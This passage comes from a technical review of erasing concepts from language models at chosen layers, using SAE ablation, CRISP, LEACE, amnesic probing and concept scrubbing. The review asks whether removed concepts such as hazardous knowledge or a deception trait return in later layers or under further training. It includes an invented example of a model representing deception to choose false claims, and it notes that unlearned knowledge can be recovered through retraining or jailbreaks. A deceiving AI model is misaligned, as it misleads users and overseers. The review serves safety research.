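| After zeroing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After zeroing and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

By the formula above, zeroing the features would score 0.86 even without retraining. Zeroing was enough here but had no effect in Farrell and colleagues' example. One likely reason is that Marks and colleagues zeroed 55 features, which could come from any layer, while Farrell and colleagues zeroed one feature at one layer. Marks and colleagues also had an easier task, since they only had to stop a small classifier from using gender, not make the language model forget it.

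*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with SAEs specialised for the kind of text involved. Without retraining, accuracy for the worst group rose from 76.0% with general SAEs to 88.5%. If changing the SAE alone can make this much difference, a comparison of layers whose SAEs differ in quality would be hard to interpret.

### The results side by side

The table counts depth from layer 0. Studies that tried only one layer or used all layers together have no best layer to report.

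| Study | Model (layers) | Concept | Layers tried | Best | Forgetting | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* | Gemma 2 2B (26) | Cybersecurity | 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, 23 | Layer 3 (15%) | 37.6% to 29.9%, with one feature at layer 3 | MMLU 56.8% to 35.8%; mathematics to 0 |
| Farrell and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B (26) | Biology | 3 (15%) | – | Similar to RMU | Worse than RMU on unrelated questions |
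| Farrell and colleagues | Gemma 2B (18) | Biology | 9 (56%) | – | One answer reversed with one feature | No loss on unrelated questions at that strength |
| *CRISP* | Gemma 2 2B (26) | Biology | 4–14 or 4–20 | 4–14 (19–58%) | 55.3% to 29.7% | MMLU unchanged at 46.3% |
| *CRISP* | Gemma 2 2B (26) | Cybersecurity | 4–14 or 4–20 | 4–14 (19–58%) | 33.9% to 27.3% | MMLU unchanged at 46.3% |
| *CRISP* | Llama 3.1 8B (32) | Biology | 4–18 or 4–28 | 4–28 (16–91%) | 68.3% to 30.9% | MMLU 61.2% to 60.3% |
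| *CRISP* | Llama 3.1 8B (32) | Cybersecurity | 4–18 or 4–28 | 4–18 (16–59%) | 41.0% to 29.4% | MMLU 61.2% to 58.9% |
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M (6) | Gender cue | All, together | – | Gender accuracy 87.4% to 54.0% | Profession accuracy rose |

None of these results shows that a single middle layer is the best place for removal, but they don't rule it out, because the only study that compared single layers didn't limit the damage. The table's most selective removals of knowledge came from *CRISP*, which suppressed features in the early, middle and sometimes late layers by changing weights in roughly the first third of the model.

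### Topics and traits

Most of this evidence concerns topics, and a topic usually has its own vocabulary. A model can recognise from a few words that a text is about computer security, so features for that topic can appear in very early layers. The layer 3 features listed in Wang and colleagues' paper fit this pattern, and several respond to the word "security" and related terms in almost any sense, including the act of securing something. Gemma 2 2B's single-token features are also concentrated in its first five layers, which include layer 3. An edit at layer 3 may therefore work mainly by disrupting how the model processes a question's wording.

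Deception, like sarcasm, has no distinctive vocabulary. "The report is finished" can be a lie or an honest statement, and the model can represent the difference only after combining the sentence with information about the situation. This probably takes more than the first four layers.

The best layer for removing a trait is therefore probably deeper than the best layer for removing a topic, but before the layers that use the trait to choose words. Steering behaviours in Llama 2 worked best at about 35% to 40% depth, which is consistent with this, but those experiments used different models and didn't test removal.

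Of the concepts targeted in the removal studies, the gender cue is the most like a trait because it appears in biographies on any subject. But it still depends largely on recognisable words, such as names and pronouns, and some of the ablated features promoted language associated with women. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) aims for something closer to removing a trait. According to *CRISP*, it uses SAE concepts to guide training and prevent unintended generalisation, rather than to remove knowledge.

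A layer sweep for deception would also need different texts. If the forget set contained fraudulent emails and the retain set contained Wikipedia articles, the usual selection method would mostly find features for money, urgency and email. Removing them at layer 3 might well make the model write fewer fraudulent emails, and an early layer would then appear best for removing deception when only a topic had been removed. As in the test proposed for sarcasm, the two sets should differ only in the trait, with the same statements made truthfully in one and as lies in the other.

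## Whether a removed concept comes back in later layers

Premise 4 is that changing one layer is enough to remove a concept. When researchers removed a grammatical property at one layer of BERT, they could often recover most of it from later layers, although in some conditions it did not return. A concept can survive because the SAE never captured all of it, because unedited features also carry it, or because later layers recompute it from other tokens.

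### What the SAE fails to reconstruct

The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the reconstruction error could be as much as 35%. An error that large could easily contain a single concept. If all directions in a vector of 4,000 numbers had equal variance, each would account for 0.025% of the total, and 35% would equal the variance of 1,400 directions.

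Some concepts that the model can use have no SAE feature of their own. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing. Templeton and colleagues estimate that an SAE would need about a billion working features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

The team left this error in place when it steered Sonnet. If a removal experiment does the same, any part of the concept that the error contains still passes to later layers.

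Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SAE reconstruction error in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear function of the original activations predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. They take this to mean that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large groups of directions. A linear probe could still read a concept from those directions.

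A larger SAE reduces only part of the error. At layer 12 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B (both 50% depth), the part that a linear function could not predict stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew, if the number of active features per token was fixed. This part probably contains fewer undiscovered features than the rest of the error, since an SAE trained on it produced less interpretable features.

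In an experiment that separated the two parts of the error, each raised the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to its size. Engels and colleagues also describe earlier work in which replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction did more harm than a random change of the same size. Later studies found no such difference when they compared the error with a shift from one real activation towards another. These results show that the error affects the model's predictions, but not how much of any one concept it contains. Training a probe for the concept on the error alone would test that more directly.

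### Other features for the same concept

Larger dictionaries also make feature splitting more common. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest SAE, two in the next and eleven in the largest, each more specific than the original. Ablating one of the eleven would leave the other ten active. A researcher who chooses a larger SAE to reduce reconstruction error may therefore have to find more features to remove a concept.

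A model can also express a concept by combining features that aren't specific to it. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and a feature for places in New York State would together identify New York City. Ablating either feature would affect many other cities.

Removing every related feature has a cost, because their directions can overlap with those of concepts worth keeping. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, calculate the minimum cost for two directions. If a linear edit deletes one and leaves the other exactly as it was, it must stretch some vectors by at least this factor:

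stretch ≥ 1 / √(1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The factor is 1.2 when ρ is 0.5, 2.3 when ρ is 0.9 and 7.1 when ρ is 0.99. If the directions are identical or exactly opposite, no linear edit can separate them.

One of the Sonnet examples shows how a concept could return after an edit has completely removed its feature. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", and measured which features halfway through the model made it prefer "sad" to "happy". The two most important were a feature for sadness and one for wanting to be alone. They conclude that the model had already partly inferred John's mood, but would process his statement further in later layers. If so, those layers could infer sadness again after an edit had removed the sadness feature.

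### What LEACE guarantees at one layer

LEACE avoids the problem of incomplete dictionaries by working from labelled examples instead of SAE features. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess if, and only if, the average activation vector is the same for every class. For example, texts that mention France and texts that don't must have the same average. LEACE makes the averages equal with this edit:

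x′ = x − W⁺·P·W·(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the vector so that the variance is equal in every direction, P keeps only the directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The edit subtracts the result from x. Of all edits of this kind that make the averages equal, this one changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance.

A concept can remain in the vectors even when their average is the same with and without it. Suppose one number in the vector is either −2 or 2, equally often, when a text mentions France, and 0 when it doesn't. Both averages are 0, so a linear probe can't detect the concept and LEACE leaves the number unchanged. But an MLP step can compute the number's absolute value, which is 2 for France and 0 otherwise. LEACE's guarantee therefore applies to linear probes at the edited layer, not to what the next layer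 can compute. Belrose and colleagues suspect that blocking every nonlinear method requires either destroying other information or knowing in detail how the data arose.

Even linear classifiers can recover some of a removed concept's influence. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's last layer, then tested a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies. They measured its bias as the difference in its rate of correct predictions between men and women in the same profession. The edit lowered this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they retrained the classifier on the edited activations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose again to 0.158. LEACE prevents a linear classifier from predicting gender across all the biographies, but one may still be able to predict it within a single profession.

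### Looking for the concept in later layers

The most direct test of premise 4 is to remove a property at one layer and train new probes on every later layer. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with the 12-layer BERT model in *Amnesic Probing*. They used an older method, INLP, which trains a linear classifier to predict the property, deletes the directions it relies on, and repeats until new classifiers fail to predict the property.

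They removed each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. After an edit at one of the first seven layers (up to 58% depth), probes at later layers were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. After an edit at one of the remaining layers, they were 17 to 46 points less accurate. So most of the information came back after an early edit, and much less came back after a late one.

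The pattern reversed when the researchers hid the word from BERT, so that it had to infer the part of speech from context. After an edit at the second layer (17% depth), probes at later layers reached only 33% to 42% accuracy, compared with 84% for a probe at the last layer of the unedited model and 32% for always guessing the most common part of speech. When the word is visible, later layers can probably recover its part of speech from other information about it. Whether a concept returns therefore depends on what else the model can use to infer it, as well as on how many layers remain after the edit.

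The exact figures from 2020 are less reliable than the general pattern because INLP is an imprecise method. In a later experiment by Belrose and colleagues, it deleted 360 dimensions to remove part of speech, compared with 17 for LEACE, and still did not remove it completely. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that mean projection and LEACE pass control tests that INLP fails.

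Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove part of speech from one BERT layer at a time, with the words visible. The edit had only a mild effect on BERT's predictions until layer 8 (67% depth), and the largest effect at layer 11 (92%). They conclude that part of speech matters most at layer 11. But BERT may also use it earlier, with later layers rebuilding it after an early edit.

Rebuilding a removed concept in later layers isn't always enough to restore the model's performance. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used LEACE to remove negation from BERT. Doing this at layer 6, about halfway through the model, lowered accuracy on a test of logical inference from 59% to 45.7%. Applying the same edit at some deeper layers improved accuracy.

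A concept may also come back because later layers would have written it again even without the edit. *The Concept Allocation Zone* describes concepts as forming in a sequence of regions across the layers, rather than in a single region followed by decline. An edit between two such regions would remove what the earlier region wrote, but the later region could still add more of the concept.

Researchers could test whether a concept comes back from other token positions by stopping attention from selecting those positions. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models recover from corrupted inputs, blocks this selection by making 4, 6 or all 8 attention heads in a layer attend equally to every token up to the current one. If a removed concept returned with normal attention but not with this change, the model would probably have rebuilt it from other positions.

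### Self-repair

Models also compensate when researchers switch off one of their components, an effect called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied it in a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention step with its output for a different prompt. They then compared how much the step had contributed directly to the score of the model's top answer with how much that score fell.

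Later layers made up for about 70% of the loss where the effect was strongest. For example, if an attention step had contributed 2 points to the answer's score, removing it would lower the score by only about 0.6. The paper places this effect in the "middle layers", but the compensation was most predictable at layer 23, about 72% of the way through the model. There, the size of the lost contribution explained 92% of the variation in how much later layers compensated.

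The compensation came from two sources. In one example, after the researchers switched off attention at layer 18, attention at layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Late MLP steps, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less than usual. At layer 23, almost all the compensation came from these MLP steps.

An answer's score may recover only because the MLP steps have stopped lowering it, so the recovery does not prove that the concept has returned. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether later layers also replace the features that the missing component would have provided.

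Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair on ordinary text when they switched off single attention heads in several families of models. It was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model overcompensated. They attribute possibly 30% of it to normalisation, which divides the final residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually makes the vector shorter, so the division makes everything that remains larger:

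change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · original score + (S/S′) · change in direct contribution

Here S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ is the divisor after it. Suppose the answer has a score of 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change in the score is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The score falls by less than half of the 0.5 that the head contributed, even though no other component has changed its output in response to the ablation.

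The size of this effect depends on the ablation method. Researchers tested one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. Replacing the head's output with output from other text reduced the divisor on 91% of these tokens, while setting it to zero reduced the divisor on all of them. Zeroing an SAE feature could affect the final scores similarly.

### An early, a middle and a late cut

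An invented example shows how rebuilding affects the choice of layer. A 20-layer model represents deception at the last token of a text. Layer 3 writes this representation with a strength of 4 units. Layers 5, 9, 13 and 17 can each detect deception from other tokens, and each restores half of what is missing from the 4 units. In the unedited model nothing is missing, so these four layers add nothing.

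The model uses the concept to select a false claim at layer 6, supporting details at layer 12, and wording at layer 18. The table shows how much of the concept reaches each of these layers when a researcher sets the concept to zero at a single point.

| Cut | Layer 6 (30%) | Layer 12 (60%) | Layer 18 (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Early, after layer 4 (20%) | 2 | 3 | 3.75 |
| Middle, after layer 10 (50%) | 4 | 0 | 3 |
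| Late, after layer 17 (85%) | 4 | 4 | 0 |

After the early cut, layer 5 restores 2 units, layer 9 adds 1, layer 13 adds 0.5 and layer 17 adds 0.25, so the concept is almost back to full strength by layer 18. After the late cut, no layer can rebuild the concept in time, but layer 6 has already selected a false claim and written it to the residual stream in other directions. The model would still make the claim, perhaps in a more honest tone. The middle cut has both problems, because it comes too late to affect layer 6 and leaves two layers that can rebuild the concept before layer 18.

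The best single cut depends on how quickly the concept returns. If each of the four layers restored only a tenth of what was missing, the early cut would leave 0.4 units at layer 6, 0.76 at layer 12 and 1.38 at layer 18, making it clearly the best of the three. BERT seems to show both fast and slow return. Part of speech came back quickly after early cuts when the word was visible, but hardly at all after a cut at the second layer when the word was hidden.

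In the example, layers 6, 12 and 18 use the concept, and removing it at any single point does not keep it from all three. Removing it after layers 5, 11 and 17 would, because each removal comes immediately before a layer that uses the concept.

### Erasing a concept at every layer

Researchers rarely know which layers use a concept, so the safest version of this approach is to edit before every layer, which Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. INLP damages too much other information to use at every layer, but LEACE makes a much smaller change each time.

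An edit at one layer changes the activations at all later ones, so a projection calculated from the original model may no longer remove the concept there. Belrose and colleagues give this as their reason for fitting LEACE one layer at a time, starting from the first and using activations that already include the earlier edits. They don't claim to have shown that later layers rebuild the concept.

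They tested the method by removing part-of-speech information from three LLaMA and four Pythia models, then measuring how well the models predicted text. The table gives the prediction loss for four of the seven models in bits per byte, where lower is better. Its controls are an edit that removes random directions and a baseline that predicts tokens only from how common they are.

| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE at every layer | Token frequencies only |
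|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Removing random directions had little effect, so the number of edits alone does not explain the damage. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on part of speech. Three of the four Pythia models did worse than the baseline that ignores context. An older removal method, SAL, raised the loss further in every model, for example to 3.24 in LLaMA 7B, which suggests that it damaged more unrelated information.

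Nearly every prediction depends on part of speech, so these figures are weak evidence of how much removing deception or knowledge of one topic would worsen a model's predictions. Belrose and colleagues call for tests with much narrower concepts. The experiment also didn't include single-layer edits of the same models for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the additional edits help prevent the concept from coming back.

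### Suppression, erasure and further training

Ablating a feature while a model runs only suppresses the concept, even if the concept never comes back in a later layer. The weights are unchanged, so the concept returns when the model runs without the edit. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) requires erasure to change the weights and to keep the concept from returning under further training or jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. *CRISP* changes the weights, so it meets the first condition.

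Samanta and colleagues examined the difference in a small autoencoder that compresses 16 features into four numbers. It is much simpler than a language model, but it let them trace exactly what each feature contributed. Two features, A and B, had opposite directions. They trained the network to stop outputting B while still outputting the others.

When the researchers held the compression step constant, B's output became useless for detecting B, scoring 0.505 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Restoring one number, that output's offset, to its earlier value raised the score to 0.815. When they let the compression step change too, restoring the offset no longer helped, and a linear probe's score fell from 0.867 to 0.511. More flexible probes still detected some information about B.

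More thorough removal can do more damage to other features. In the same network, linear probes could no longer detect B after LEACE was applied, but the error in reconstructing A more than doubled because the two features shared an axis. Suppressing B's output did not harm A.

The researchers also tried a change that made B's output larger without restoring its meaning. The output was then strongest when B was absent, and its score was 0.159. A test of whether knowledge has returned should therefore include cases where the right answer doesn't involve the concept. Otherwise, a model that mentions the concept indiscriminately could appear to have recovered it.

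Samanta and colleagues cite several studies from 2026 as showing that unlearning can leave recoverable behaviour and internal signals. Further training can reveal these traces even when a model no longer shows the unlearned ability. *Lost but not erased* (2026) trained speech models on one language and then on another, and the models lost the first. When the researchers later trained the models on German, those that had once learned it reached 70% accuracy sooner than those whose first language had been English. This advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the earliest layers.

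These models forgot German through later training rather than a deliberate edit, so the result may not carry over to concept removal in language models. But if removed concepts leave similar traces in early layers, an edit at half depth would not change them. To test this, researchers could retrain an edited model on the concept and compare it with a model that never learned it. Both would improve, but if the edited model learned it sooner, that would mean the edit had left something behind.
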